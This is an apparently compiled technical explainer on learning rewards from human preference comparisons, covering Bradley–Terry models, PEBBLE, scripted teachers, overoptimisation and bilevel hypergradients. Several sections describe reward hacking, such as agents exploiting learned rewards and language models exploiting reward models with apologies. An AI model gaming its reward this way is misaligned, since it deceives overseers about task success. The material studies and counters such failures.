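# Using an agent's own trajectories to regularise reward learning from human preferences

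## How a reward is learned from comparisons of behaviour

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an agent on a task for which nobody can write down a good numerical score. A person, or a program standing in for one, watches two short clips of the agent's behaviour and picks the better one. A neural network learns from many such choices to assign a reward to every moment of behaviour. This training alternates with that of the agent, which uses a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm to maximise the total reward. As the agent improves, it behaves in ways that no one has yet compared, and the network can score this new behaviour wrongly. One family of methods addresses this problem by including the agent's current behaviour in the network's training objective.

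Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) gave the method its present form in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They ran three processes at the same time. The agent acted in its environment and learned from the reward network's scores, a human compared pairs of clips one to two seconds long, and supervised learning refitted the network to all the comparisons so far. With 700 human comparisons per task, their agents nearly matched agents trained on the real reward in eight simulated robotics tasks, although each human-feedback result came from a single run. They also used 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour, to teach a one-legged simulated robot to do backflips, a behaviour for which a reward would be hard to write by hand.

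### A simulated walker

Suppose the agent is a two-legged figure that moves in a vertical plane inside a physics simulator. At each time step it receives a state, s, which is a list of 24 numbers describing its posture and motion. It responds with an action, a, which consists of six numbers between −1 and 1 that drive its joints. The rule it uses to choose actions from states is its policy, here a neural network that outputs a probability distribution over actions. Running the policy produces a trajectory, which is a sequence of states and actions. A segment is a short clip of a trajectory.

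In ordinary reinforcement learning, the environment also returns a reward at each step, a number calculated by a rule that someone has programmed. For the walker, the reward increases with how upright the torso is, how high it is, and how fast the walker moves forward. The agent tries to maximise the discounted return, which is the sum of all future rewards, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ. With γ = 0.99, a common setting, a reward a hundred steps ahead counts about 37% as much as an immediate one.

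The preference-based version replaces the programmed reward with a reward model, a function r(s, a; ν) that gives each state and action a number, where ν is the adjustable weights of a neural network. An episode of walking therefore has two totals. The learned return is the sum of the model's rewards over the episode, and the true return is the sum of the programmed rewards, which the agent never receives. Much of the later argument depends on how much these two returns differ.

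### From comparisons to numbers

A comparison gives no score, only an order, so the method needs an assumption that links the two. Nearly everyone in this field uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from a statistics paper of 1952 on paired comparisons. Write R(σ) for the summed reward of a segment σ under the reward model. The probability that the teacher, the person or program doing the comparing, prefers segment σ¹ to segment σ⁰ is then

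P(σ¹ ≻ σ⁰) = exp R(σ¹) / [exp R(σ¹) + exp R(σ⁰)].

Dividing top and bottom by exp R(σ¹) shows that this is a logistic function of the difference R(σ¹) − R(σ⁰). Christiano and colleagues compare it to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other.

For example, the current reward model might give a summed reward of 2 to a clip of the walker striding and 1 to a clip of it shuffling. It would then predict that the teacher will prefer the striding clip with probability e² / (e² + e¹) = 7.39 / 10.11, or 0.73.

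Training compares such predictions with the labels. A label y puts all its weight on the preferred clip, or half on each if the teacher calls a tie, and if the teacher cannot compare the clips at all the pair drops out. The weights ν then move so as to reduce the cross-entropy loss

L(ν) = −Σ [ y(1) log P(σ¹ ≻ σ⁰) + y(0) log P(σ⁰ ≻ σ¹) ],

with the sum running over all labelled pairs. If the teacher did prefer the stride, this pair contributes −log 0.73 = 0.31 to the loss. Had the teacher preferred the shuffle, it would contribute −log 0.27 = 1.31. The slope of the loss with respect to a clip's summed reward is the predicted probability minus the label, so a label for the stride pushes its sum up with a force of 0.27 and the shuffle's down by the same amount, whereas the surprising label would push the other way with a force of 0.73. Pairs that the model already predicts well have little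 further effect.

The summed rewards of the two clips affect this loss only through their difference. Sums of 102 and 101 also give a probability of 0.73, and adding a constant to every step's reward changes nothing as long as the clips are equally long, which in practice they are. Comparisons therefore leave the overall level of the reward undetermined, so Christiano and colleagues rescaled the model's output to zero mean and a constant spread before the agent trained on it. The size of the difference does change the predicted probability. Sums of 4 and 2, for example, give 0.88 instead of 0.73. When labels never contradict one another, the loss keeps falling as the differences grow, so something else has to limit them. One method in the 2017 work was to assume that the human answers at random 10% of the time, which keeps every predicted probability between 0.05 and 0.95.

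### The PEBBLE training loop

Christiano and colleagues trained their policies with on-policy algorithms, which learn from fresh experience and then discard it. These algorithms work well with a reward that keeps changing, but they need a lot of simulation. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) showed how to reuse old experience, and its training loop became the standard starting point for simulated robot control. The settings below are from the implementation of that loop in *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021).

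The loop begins with the agent training without a teacher. A walker with random weights falls over and twitches, and comparing two clips of this gives almost no information about the teacher's preferences. For the first 10,000 steps, the agent therefore trains on an intrinsic reward for novelty, which is the logarithm of the distance between its current state and the k-th nearest state among those it has visited. Maximising this reward spreads out the agent's states, so the first clips shown to the teacher contain a variety of movements. The agent stores all transitions from this phase in a replay buffer.

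Next the algorithm picks segments to compare, 50 steps long for the walker and 25 for robot-arm tasks. It can draw pairs uniformly from the buffer, but more often it draws a larger batch and keeps the pairs the reward model is most uncertain about. Uncertainty is measured by how much several copies of the model disagree, or by how close a single copy's prediction is to 50:50. Selecting by uncertainty beat uniform sampling in the B-Pref tests on a four-legged walker, but Christiano and colleagues found that it worsened results on some of their tasks.

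In each session, the teacher labels the chosen pairs, and the reward model then trains on minibatches of labelled pairs with the cross-entropy loss. For the walker, there is a session every 20,000 steps, and a typical budget is 1,000 labels, used 100 per session. The budget therefore runs out after ten sessions, roughly 200,000 steps into training, and from then on the policy learns from a reward model that receives no new labels.

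Once the reward model is updated, the rewards stored in the buffer are out of date, because earlier versions of the model assigned them. PEBBLE therefore relabels every transition in the buffer with the updated model, so that the agent can reuse its past experience. Without this relabelling, the agent would learn from several inconsistent reward functions at once.

The policy update itself uses soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm, meaning one that can learn from transitions that earlier policies produced. SAC trains two things in turn. A critic Q(s, a) estimates the discounted return that follows from taking action a in state s, by shrinking the squared gap between Q(s, a) and

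r(s, a; ν) + γ [ Q(s′, a′) − α log π(a′ | s′) ],

where s′ is the next state, a′ an action that the current policy π would take there, and Q on this side comes from a slowly updated copy of the critic. The policy then shifts towards actions with a high value of Q(s, a) − α log π(a | s). The α term rewards the policy for staying somewhat random, which keeps it exploring. The agent goes on acting, the buffer grows, and at the next session the cycle returns to the choice of clips. When Lee and colleagues set PEBBLE against an updated version of the 2017 method, with the same pre-training and the same way of choosing clips for both, PEBBLE did better in most environments and by a wide margin on the robot-arm tasks.

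The reward model in this loop is an ensemble of three small networks. According to the appendix of *PEBBLE*, each has three layers of 256 units with leaky ReLU activations, and a tanh function bounds its output. Lee and colleagues use the same design in B-Pref. Each step's learned reward lies strictly between −1 and 1, so the model can give negative rewards even where the programmed reward cannot go below zero. The total lies between −50 and 50 for a 50-step clip, and between −1,000 and 1,000 for a 1,000-step episode. The bound loosely limits how far an added term can push learned rewards up or down. Lee and colleagues plotted the learned and programmed rewards over time and judged them reasonably well aligned apart from this difference in scale.

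Papers from 2026 still build on these parts. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) keeps the PEBBLE loop, with SAC as the policy learner, and adds a learned measure of how far to trust each of several teachers, some of whom consistently pick the worse clip. *PrefMoE* (2026) describes a plain network that scores each state-action pair separately as the most common kind of reward model in the field, though its own experiments also include transformers that read whole segments.

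### Scripted teachers

Few of the labels in this literature come from people. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, a contractor took three to five seconds per comparison. At that speed, the 10,000 labels that B-Pref allows for a robot-arm task would take 8 to 14 hours, and a careful study repeats each experiment about ten times. Researchers therefore use a scripted teacher, a program that labels the clip with the higher total reward as preferred. It uses the benchmark's programmed reward, which is hidden from the agent. Researchers can also use this reward to measure the true return at the end, which they couldn't do if the goal were a real person's unstated wishes.

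A scripted teacher that is never wrong makes the problem easier than it would be with a human teacher. Lee and colleagues built B-Pref to address this, giving the scripted teacher five kinds of human failing, one at a time, to isolate the effect of each.

| Teacher | How it answers | Setting in B-Pref |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Prefers the clip with the higher hidden reward | No errors |
| Stochastic | Draws its answer from a Bradley–Terry probability over hidden rewards | Rationality constant of 1 |
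| Mistake | Answers as the oracle does, then flips some labels | 10% of labels |
| Myopic | Gives more weight to the end of the clip | Weight shrinks by a factor of 0.9 per step back |
| Skip | Refuses to compare two poor clips | Threshold moves with the agent's skill |
| Equal | Declares a tie when the sums are close | Threshold moves with the agent's skill |

With the myopic teacher, the first step of a 50-step clip has a weight of about 0.006, and the last ten or so steps decide most comparisons. The moving threshold is the current policy's average return, scaled down to the length of a clip and multiplied by 0.1. *RIME* (2024), a method for coping with wrong labels, uses the same rule for its "equal" teacher. If the walker currently averages a return of 600 over 1,000 steps, a typical 50-step clip has a return of 30, and two clips count as equal if their returns are within 3 of each other.

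In the B-Pref experiments, wrong labels from the mistake and stochastic teachers often made both algorithms perform poorly. Ties and skipped pairs did no harm and sometimes helped, and on the four-legged walker they led to better results than the oracle's forced choices. Christiano and colleagues found that human labels on simulated robots were between half as efficient as scripted labels and equally efficient, except on a four-legged "ant", where human labels did better, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. This is reassuring about results obtained with scripted labels, but it rests on few runs.

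Five years later, papers still commonly assume a teacher that never makes mistakes. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises most earlier work, including PEBBLE, for this assumption. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) partly relaxes it on its simulated control tasks, where a scripted teacher declares ties when returns are close. The budget for these tasks is fixed at 2,000 pairs.

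### The two benchmark suites

The walker comes from *DeepMind Control Suite* (Tassa, Doron and colleagues, 2018), a set of simulated bodies and tasks designed so that scores would be comparable. Almost every reward in it lies between 0 and 1 per step, and every evaluation episode lasts 1,000 steps, so true returns run from 0 to 1,000. The walker has three tasks, which are to stand, walk and run. The suite's cheetah, a flat two-legged runner, has a simpler reward that grows in proportion to forward speed and reaches its maximum of 1 at ten metres per second. A cheetah that holds five metres per second for a whole episode scores 500. A full 1,000 is rare, but *dm_control* (2020), a later description of the software, treats anything below 800 as clearly sub-optimal. An agent whose score rises from, say, 400 to 500 therefore still does the task badly.

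Meta-World is a suite of manipulation tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as opening a door, pressing a button or sweeping an object into a hole. The first version, in *Meta-World* (2019), has 50 tasks, as does a standardised revision, *Meta-World+* (2025). Each action consists of four numbers, three to move the hand and one for the gripper. *To Retain or to Adapt?* (2026), which uses ten of the tasks, gives the current format: 39 observed numbers and episodes of at most 500 steps, with a graded reward at each step and a flag for success. A scripted teacher labels clips from the graded reward, but papers usually report the share of episodes that end in success. A method can therefore raise the graded reward, for example by bringing the hand close to the button, without changing the reported figure. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) trains on Meta-World with a vision-language model, a network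 that takes both images and text, as the teacher, and calls the suite widely used in preference-based work.

### Reward hacking, distribution shift and regularisers

Reward hacking means gaining a high return under the reward in use, here the learned one, without doing the intended task. It can also happen with hand-written rewards. Lee, Smith and Abbeel give the example of a walker that scores well under the benchmark suite's own reward while moving on one leg. A scripted teacher that uses the same reward would rate that gait highly, so even a high true return on these benchmarks is only a proxy for what a person would want.

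Distribution shift is the difference between the behaviour a reward model was fitted on and the behaviour it later scores. Some shift is unavoidable in the PEBBLE loop because training is meant to change how the agent behaves.

A regulariser is a term added to a training objective to favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. A familiar example is an L2 penalty, which adds the sum of the squared network weights to the loss and so favours small weights. Christiano and colleagues used one on their reward model and tuned its strength until the loss on held-out comparisons was between 1.1 and 1.5 times the loss on the training comparisons. Unlike an L2 penalty, which depends only on the network's weights, a regulariser built from the agent's own trajectories also depends on the policy, so its value changes with the agent's behaviour even if the reward model stays the same.

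## Why a learned reward fails as the agent changes

Papers on preference-based reinforcement learning use "distribution shift" for two problems that need different remedies. The first is stale data, where the reward model has to score clips from later policies than those it was fitted on. The second is a dependence missing from the training loss. Changing the reward changes the policy, which changes the behaviour on which the reward model has to be accurate. The usual cross-entropy loss treats the labelled clips as fixed, so its gradient does not account for this effect. Fresh labels fix stale data, though collecting them takes more human effort. They do not add the missing dependence, because the loss treats each new batch of clips as fixed too.

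### Three behaviours, two of them labelled

Suppose the walker can do three things in a clip: shuffle, stride, or dive, which means throwing itself forward and landing on its face. The hidden reward gives the shuffle 1, the stride 2 and the dive 0. Early policies only shuffle and stride, so every label ranks a stride above a shuffle, and the reward model has learned sums of 1 for the shuffle and 2 for the stride. The dive's learned sum, x, does not appear in the loss, so it depends on how the network extrapolates. If the network has learned to score faster clips higher, x might be 3.

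If each clip is treated as a single choice, SAC with α = 1 picks each behaviour with a probability proportional to the exponential of its learned sum. The reward models with x = 3 and x = 0 have exactly the same loss on the labels. With x = 3, the agent dives 67% of the time, strides 24% and shuffles 9%, for an average true return of 0.58. With x = 0, it would stride 67% of the time and dive only 9%, for an average of 1.58.

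So far the problem is stale data, and comparing a dive with a stride fixes it. The model gives the stride a 0.27 probability of winning, but the teacher prefers it. The derivative of the loss with respect to x is therefore 0.73, and gradient descent lowers x. But this correction could not happen until the agent had dived and the next labelling session had taken place.

The missing dependence matters once dives are among the labelled clips. Let p(x) be the share of the time that the agent dives, and suppose that the same share of the pairs sets a dive against a stride. The other pairs set a stride against a shuffle and contribute 0.31 each. The average loss on the agent's own behaviour is then

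J(x) = [1 − p(x)] × 0.31 + p(x) ℓ(x), with ℓ(x) = log(1 + e^(x−2)),

and its slope has two parts:

J′(x) = p(x) ℓ′(x) + p′(x) [ℓ(x) − 0.31].

Standard training treats the mix of clips as fixed, so it computes only the part with ℓ′, which is 0.49 at x = 3. The part with p′, which is 0.22, arises because lowering x makes the agent dive less, so fewer of its clips fall where the model predicts badly. Here both parts push x down, so leaving one out weakens the correction without reversing it.

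The two forces can also conflict. Suppose the dive is replaced by a run that the teacher prefers to the stride, and that the model underrates the run at x = 0. Fresh labels push x up with a force of 0.08, but the dependence on the policy pushes it down with a force of 0.15, because an agent that seldom runs produces few of the clips on which the model is wrong. Minimising the complete objective would therefore steer the agent away from the run, the best of its three behaviours. The usual loss does omit the dependence on the policy, but including it does not automatically give a better reward.

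### Labels from the start of training only

The most direct test of stale data is an ablation in which Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the beginning of training instead of throughout it. They ran each variant of the method five times on simulated robots, with 700 scripted labels, and, with few exceptions, three times on Atari games, with 5,000 to 5,500 labels. Agents trained only on early labels performed poorly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events. The reward model had captured only part of the true reward, and maximising that part led to behaviour that did not appear in any early clip.

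The full method collects labels throughout training. On the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons come from a randomly initialised policy, and the labelling rate then decays, reaching half its initial value after two million time steps. On Atari, the reward model trains only on the latest 3,000 labels, so that new behaviour has enough weight.

With labels spread out in this way, the robots did nearly as well as with the real reward, even though the loss still didn't include the reward's effect on the policy. Stale data therefore seems to explain most of the failure on the robot tasks. However, the ablation is an extreme case, because its labels come from agents that can hardly do the task.

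### A new agent on an old reward

Fresh labels keep the reward model accurate in the states the agent currently visits, but not necessarily elsewhere. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, tested this by freezing a learned reward and training a new agent on it from random weights. They called the original agent the sampler and the new one the relearner.

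Their main experiment used the simulated runner HalfCheetah, with SAC and relabelling as in PEBBLE. They kept the number of scripted comparisons at 2,000, collected over 50 rounds, and varied the sampler's total training from one to eight million steps. They ran reward learning ten times for each setting and trained five relearners on each learned reward.

Longer training improved the samplers (the agents trained alongside the reward model) but worsened the relearners (new agents trained from scratch on the finished reward). McKinney and colleagues found that the labelled clips from an eight-million-step run were concentrated at high true reward, while those from a one-million-step run covered the whole range. They suggest that the reward model overfits to good running and gives poor guidance to a beginner, which has to get through bad and middling states first. This is the stale-data problem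 in reverse, because the reward was fitted on a skilled agent and has to score a clumsy one.

A second experiment shows the mechanism more clearly. On a 20 by 20 grid, a small doorway joins two rooms, and the agent earns reward for staying in the inside room. Samplers rarely visited the outside room, so the labels hardly constrained the learned reward there, and single networks sometimes scored cells in that room higher than any cell inside. Almost as many relearners did much worse than their samplers as did much better, and some earned almost no reward. Averaging five reward networks removed these failures because the networks' spurious peaks partly cancelled. The samplers performed about the same with or without averaging.

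The HalfCheetah result does not hold in every environment. On a simpler grid, longer training of the sampler did not significantly harm relearners, though McKinney and colleagues warn that their environments and hidden rewards are simple. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) ran the same test on rewards made by learning a correction to an existing proxy. It found that these rewards mostly still worked when policies were retrained from new random seeds, but it advises training the new policy for as many steps as the repair used. Most papers on regularised reward learning report the return of the agent trained alongside the reward model, and a high return for that agent is therefore weak evidence about the reward.

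### Optimising too hard

In the HalfCheetah experiment the agent changed because it started again, but an agent also changes as it keeps optimising. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of this in language models. A "gold" reward model with six billion parameters stood in for human judges and labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. A tenth of the pairs were held out for testing, and smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from the rest. Gao and colleagues then optimised responses against a proxy and tracked how the gold model scored them.

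They measured how far the optimised policy π had moved from the initial policy π₀ by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log[π/π₀] over the responses that π produces. It is zero when the two are identical. Writing d for its square root, they fitted the gold score by

R(d) = d(α − βd) for choosing the best of n responses, and
R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β are fitted constants, unrelated to SAC's α. The first curve peaks at d = α/2β and then falls, even though the proxy's own score keeps rising. More labels raised the gold score and reduced the damage, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than chance.

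Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, modelled how the achievable gain depends on the number of labels. The gain grows as the square root of log M or K, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of comparisons and K the permitted KL divergence. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 comparisons raises log M by a third, so the policy can usefully move a third further in KL divergence, but the gain rises by only about 15%. The law fitted their language-model experiments closely, with R² between 97% and 99%. It can be used to estimate how much gain M comparisons can support, but it does not remove the need to collect them.

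*Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) provides more recent evidence from control and studies a planner instead of a trained policy. At every step, the planner generates 256 noisy variations on the plan of a policy cloned from existing data, scores each over 20 steps with a learned reward, and carries out the first action of their weighted average. A temperature sets how strongly the weights favour the top-scored plans, so lowering it makes the search harder. The planner uses the true simulator, so the reward model is the only learned part of the scoring.

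| Task | Comparisons used to fit the reward | True return, gentler search | True return, harder search |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,000, crowd workers | 480 | 262 |
| Hopper | 2,000, crowd workers | 468 | 356 |
| Drawer opening | 500, scripted | 707 | 504 |
| Drawer opening | 2,000, scripted | 899 | 948 |
| Plate sliding | 500, scripted | 950 | 436 |
| Plate sliding | 2,000, scripted | 977 | 319 |

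On HalfCheetah, the same planner improved from 884 to 980 when it searched against the true reward, so the learned reward caused the loss there. Hopper is less clear, because harder search also hurt with the true reward. The robot fell over for reasons that planning 20 steps ahead does not reveal. More labels made search safe on the drawer task but did not help on the plate task. But one of the experimenters also gave 300 labels, comparing clips without knowing which was which, and agreed with the true ranking on 97.6% of the pairs they decided. With those labels, hard search left the drawer shut in all 20 runs, while the cloned policy alone opened it every time.

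The reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons stayed between 0.75 and 0.97 while true return fell by up to 76%. Bakshi and Bose show how accuracy can stay high while return falls. As the planner searches harder, the expected true return of a plan drawn from its exponential weights changes at a rate equal to the covariance between learned and true return under those weights. True return therefore rises only while the reward model correctly ranks the plans the planner currently favours, and accuracy on held-out pairs from older data is weak evidence that it does. Of the fixes they tried, labelling the planner's own trajectories helped most, which also suggests that stale data is the problem.

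Even this may understate the problem, because a total return can hide a particular fault. *CriticHack* (2026), which optimises robot policies against visual reward models, reports cases where task success rises while a specific error, such as acting on the wrong object, becomes more common.

New labels do not always eliminate over-optimisation. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that it persisted in language-model training even when the reward model was refitted in rounds. Restarting each round from the original policy was the most robust choice, but it left less room for improvement.

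### Holding a policy near a reference

The standard way to limit this problem in language-model training is to penalise the policy π for moving away from π₀, the model before reinforcement learning. The policy maximises the expected value of r − β log[π/π₀], where r is the learned reward and β now sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty makes sense because π₀ already writes fluent text, and the first labelled responses usually come from it or a similar model. Staying close to π₀ therefore keeps both the quality of the text and the accuracy of the reward model acceptable.

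A walker trained from scratch begins with random weights and falls over. Pre-training in *PEBBLE* gives it a policy that only seeks novelty, so a penalty for leaving that policy would keep it flailing in varied ways. Learning to walk also takes the policy far from where it started. If each of the six joint commands has a Gaussian distribution, and learning to walk shifts each mean by one standard deviation, the KL divergence is 6 × ½ = 3 at every step and about 3,000 over an episode. A penalty strong enough to prevent that shift would also prevent the walker from learning to walk.

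In *REBEL*, Chakraborty, Singh and colleagues (2023) argue that robot learning needs a regulariser on the reward instead of the policy because it has no stable base policy to stay close to. The argument is sound for training from scratch but does not cover all of robotics. Bakshi and Bose got a competent reference by cloning their drawer policy from ten scripted demonstrations, and hard search against the learned reward still ruined it. The KL penalty also has limits in language models. Gao and colleagues found that it worked much like early stopping, with no better gold score at a given KL distance, although they caution that this may depend on their settings.

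A side observation by Gao and colleagues is more relevant to robots. PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm they used, also limits how far each update moves the policy from a recent version of itself. This seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty for moving away from the initial model, though they could not explain why. Any learning agent has a recent version to stay close to, even if its starting point was poor.

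### Does the missing dependence explain PEBBLE's shortfall?

Chakraborty and colleagues go further, arguing that PEBBLE falls short of the maximum return in large part because its reward learning ignores the current policy. In their plot, it reaches a return of around 500 out of a possible 1,000.

Taken literally, this is wrong, because PEBBLE's labelling sessions draw on the agent's latest behaviour, so the policy already influences the reward through the data. The algorithm in *REBEL* also gathers pairs from the current policy. PEBBLE lacks the p′ part of the slope in the walker example, but the plot can't distinguish the effect of that omission from the more ordinary explanations.

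The most obvious of these is a shortage of labels. Once the label budget runs out, the walker keeps changing but its reward model gets no new labels. Chakraborty and colleagues' comparison supports this explanation, because SURF does better than PEBBLE. SURF extends PEBBLE by using data augmentation to get more from the same labels, and it adds no dependence on the policy. Exploration and training time also matter. In McKinney and colleagues' experiment, samplers with the same loss and the same 2,000 comparisons earned more reward simply because they trained for longer. The choice of clips may also waste labels on pairs that carry little information about the agent's current behaviour. The benchmark's maximum score is 1,000, so the fair comparison is with an agent trained on the hidden reward for the same number of steps.

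Two experiments would help settle whether the missing dependence is the main cause of the gap between plain PEBBLE and the hidden-reward agent. The first would give plain PEBBLE many more labels, spread over the whole of training. If the gap closes, the missing dependence was not the main cause. The second would keep the labels, steps and choice of clips fixed and switch only the added term on and off. If performance is better with the term, the term is useful, though possibly for a different reason than the one given.

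### What an added term can supply

The agent-preference term in *REBEL* is the current policy's expected learned return multiplied by λ, a weight set by hand. In the walker example, this means multiplying each behaviour's probability by its learned sum, adding the products and scaling the total by λ. At x = 3, the term's slope with respect to the learned sum is 0.67λ for the dive, 0.24λ for the stride and 0.09λ for the shuffle. Computing these slopes requires no labels. Before the teacher has seen a dive, the cross-entropy loss has zero slope in x, but the added term does not. The term can therefore act on new behaviour as soon as the agent produces it, and whenever the reward model is refitted after the label budget has run out. It can also break ties between reward models that fit the labels equally well, such as the two with x = 3 and x = 0.

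The term does not measure whether the new behaviour is good. If its sign lowers the learned return, it penalises the dive, but it would also penalise an excellent run. With the opposite sign, it favours whatever the agent already does, including dives. Chakraborty and colleagues want a high return at the current policy because the new reward should then stay close to the one used to train that policy. This resembles PPO's limit on each policy update, applied to the reward instead, and it helps only if the earlier reward was roughly right.

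A reward model can get information about the policy in other ways. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) uses the hidden states of the policy, a language model. These states differ when a response exploits the reward model, for example by including an apology that the reward model has learned to score too highly.

The added term also differs from the dependence that the usual loss leaves out. Its slope with respect to the dive's reward uses p, the current share of dives, and holds the policy fixed. The missing part of the slope uses p′, the rate at which that share changes with the reward. In the example, a one-line formula gives p′, but for a real walker p′ depends on the outcome of a whole run of reinforcement learning.

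## The two-level problem and its cost

A bilevel problem can express how the policy depends on the reward by nesting one optimisation inside another. The inner optimisation trains a policy on a given reward. The outer one selects the reward based on how the resulting policy behaves. The gradient of the outer objective, including the reward's effect on the inner solution, is called the hypergradient.

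Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *PARL*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2024, wrote preference-based reinforcement learning in this form. Let θ be the weights of the policy network and V(ν, θ) the expected learned return of that policy under a reward model with weights ν. The inner problem is

θ*(ν) = argmax over θ of V(ν, θ).

The outer problem is to choose ν so as to maximise

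F(ν) = E[ f(ν; τ⁰, τ¹, y) ], with τ⁰ and τ¹ drawn from the policy θ*(ν),

where f is the log-probability that the reward model gives to the teacher's label y on the two trajectories. It is the usual cross-entropy loss for one pair with the sign reversed. The reward weights enter F twice, through the prediction f and through the policy that generates the trajectories.

The framework also covers problems without preferences. In one of PARL's examples, a designer who wants a robot arm to use little energy chooses where to put a workbench, and the arm learns to carry parts to it. As in reward learning, the designer's choice affects the outcome through what the arm learns to do. In most earlier work on bilevel optimisation, by contrast, the outer data do not depend on the inner solution.

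PARL's inner problem has no entropy bonus, so the best policy may be deterministic. Both trajectories come from that policy, and in a deterministic simulator they would then be identical if they started from the same state. Comparing them would provide no information for training the reward model. SAC avoids this by keeping its policy somewhat random.

### Deriving the hypergradient

Write F as a sum over all possible pairs and labels, each weighted by its probability ρ under the policy θ*(ν). The product rule gives one term for the change in f and another for the change in ρ. Since ∇ρ = ρ ∇log ρ, both are averages over the policy's own trajectories:

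∇F = E[ ∇f ] + E[ f ∇log ρ ].

The average of ∇f is the direct part, which is the gradient that ordinary reward learning uses. The other average is the indirect part, which accounts for the change in behaviour.

The probability of a trajectory is the product of the probabilities of its starting state, its actions and the simulator's transitions. Of these, only the action probabilities depend on ν. The teacher's answer to a given pair of trajectories does not depend on ν, so the gradient of log ρ with respect to ν is the sum of ∇log π(a | s) over every step of both trajectories. By the chain rule, each term is dθ*/dν times the gradient of log π(a | s) with respect to θ.

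The remaining unknown is dθ*/dν, the change in the best policy when the reward changes. At the best policy, the slope of the return is zero:

∇_θ V(ν, θ*(ν)) = 0.

This holds for every ν, so its derivative with respect to ν is zero too:

∇²_νθ V + (dθ*/dν) ∇²_θ V = 0, and hence dθ*/dν = −∇²_νθ V [∇²_θ V]⁻¹.

This step is the implicit function theorem. The mixed second derivative ∇²_νθ V measures how hard a change in each reward weight pushes on each policy weight. The Hessian ∇²_θ V, the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the policy weights, measures how sharply the return curves around its maximum. Its inverse turns the push into a distance, because the same push moves the policy further where the return is flat. The complete hypergradient is

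∇F = E[ ∇f ] − ∇²_νθ V [∇²_θ V]⁻¹ g, with g = E[ f Σ ∇_θ log π(a | s) ].

### The dive by hand

The dive example has a single reward weight, x, the learned sum of a dive. Give the policy a single weight too, with θ the log-odds of diving, so that the share of dives is p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). When the agent does not dive, it shuffles or strides, and with SAC's α = 1 these two options are together worth c = log(e + e²) = 2.31, including their entropy bonus. The agent's objective is then

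V(x, θ) = p x + (1 − p) c − p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

Its slope in θ is p(1 − p)(x − c − θ), which is zero at θ* = x − c. With x = 3, θ* is 0.69 and p is 0.67, as before. At that point the mixed second derivative is p(1 − p) = 0.22 and the Hessian is −0.22. Dividing the first by the second and reversing the sign gives dθ*/dx = 1, so raising the dive's reward by a small amount raises its log-odds by the same amount. The share of dives therefore rises at a rate of p′ = p(1 − p) × 1 = 0.22 per unit of reward.

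For this agent, the average loss J from the earlier example equals −F, and this p′ makes the indirect part of J's slope 0.22. Adding the direct part, 0.49, gives a total slope of 0.71, so gradient descent lowers the dive's reward about 45% faster than ordinary training, which uses only the direct part.

### The price of an inverse Hessian

In the example, applying the inverse Hessian means dividing one number by another. A walker policy with two hidden layers of 1,024 units, the width used in PARL's experiments on the DeepMind suite, has about 1.09 million weights. For a policy with a million weights, the Hessian has 10¹² entries and takes four terabytes at four bytes each. The number of operations needed for exact inversion grows with the cube of the number of weights, so one inversion takes on the order of 10¹⁸ operations, and a network twice as large takes eight times as many. The matrix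 also changes with every reward update.

Computing power is not the only difficulty. The Hessian is an average over trajectories, so in practice it has to be estimated from a sample, and inverting it magnifies the sampling errors in directions where the return is nearly flat. The formula also holds only at θ*, so a training run has to finish before each reward update. Finally, f contains the teacher's label, so the indirect part needs labels on trajectories from the current policy. Once a PEBBLE run has used up its label budget, it can't get the labels needed to estimate this part.

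The usual approximations avoid forming the inverse Hessian, because the hypergradient requires only its product with the vector g. This product is the solution z of ∇²_θ V z = g. The conjugate gradient method solves for z using repeated products of the Hessian and a vector. Automatic differentiation can compute each product with a few times as much computation as an ordinary gradient, without storing the Hessian.

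Another approach is to take a few policy updates and differentiate through them. In the dive example, one gradient step of size 1 from the optimum gives dθ/dx = 0.22 instead of 1, which reduces the indirect part from 0.22 to 0.05. Ten steps recover 92% of the correct value. A truncated Neumann series, which replaces the inverse with a finite sum of matrix powers, gives the same numbers here. Approximations with few steps or terms therefore tend to understate how far the policy will move, especially where the return is flat. First-order methods drop the second derivatives altogether.

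### PARL's algorithm and guarantee

PARL's algorithm, A-PARL, takes K policy-gradient steps on the current reward and treats the result as if it were θ*. It then puts this policy into the hypergradient formula and takes one step on the reward weights. The two stages repeat for T rounds.

Chakraborty and colleagues' formula for the Hessian omits a term. It averages the learned rewards multiplied by the second derivatives of log π, but differentiating an expected return twice also produces a term with the product of two first derivatives. Without that term, the Hessian depends on the overall level of the reward, which comparisons leave undetermined. In the dive example without the entropy bonus, adding 10 to every learned sum changes the Hessian from their formula by −2.2 but doesn't change the true Hessian or the agent's ranking of behaviours.

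The convergence theorem bounds the average squared length of the hypergradient over T rounds by a constant divided by T. Reaching an average of ε therefore takes a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε. The hypergradient can vanish at a poor reward, so the theorem guarantees only a stationary point, which may not be the best reward.

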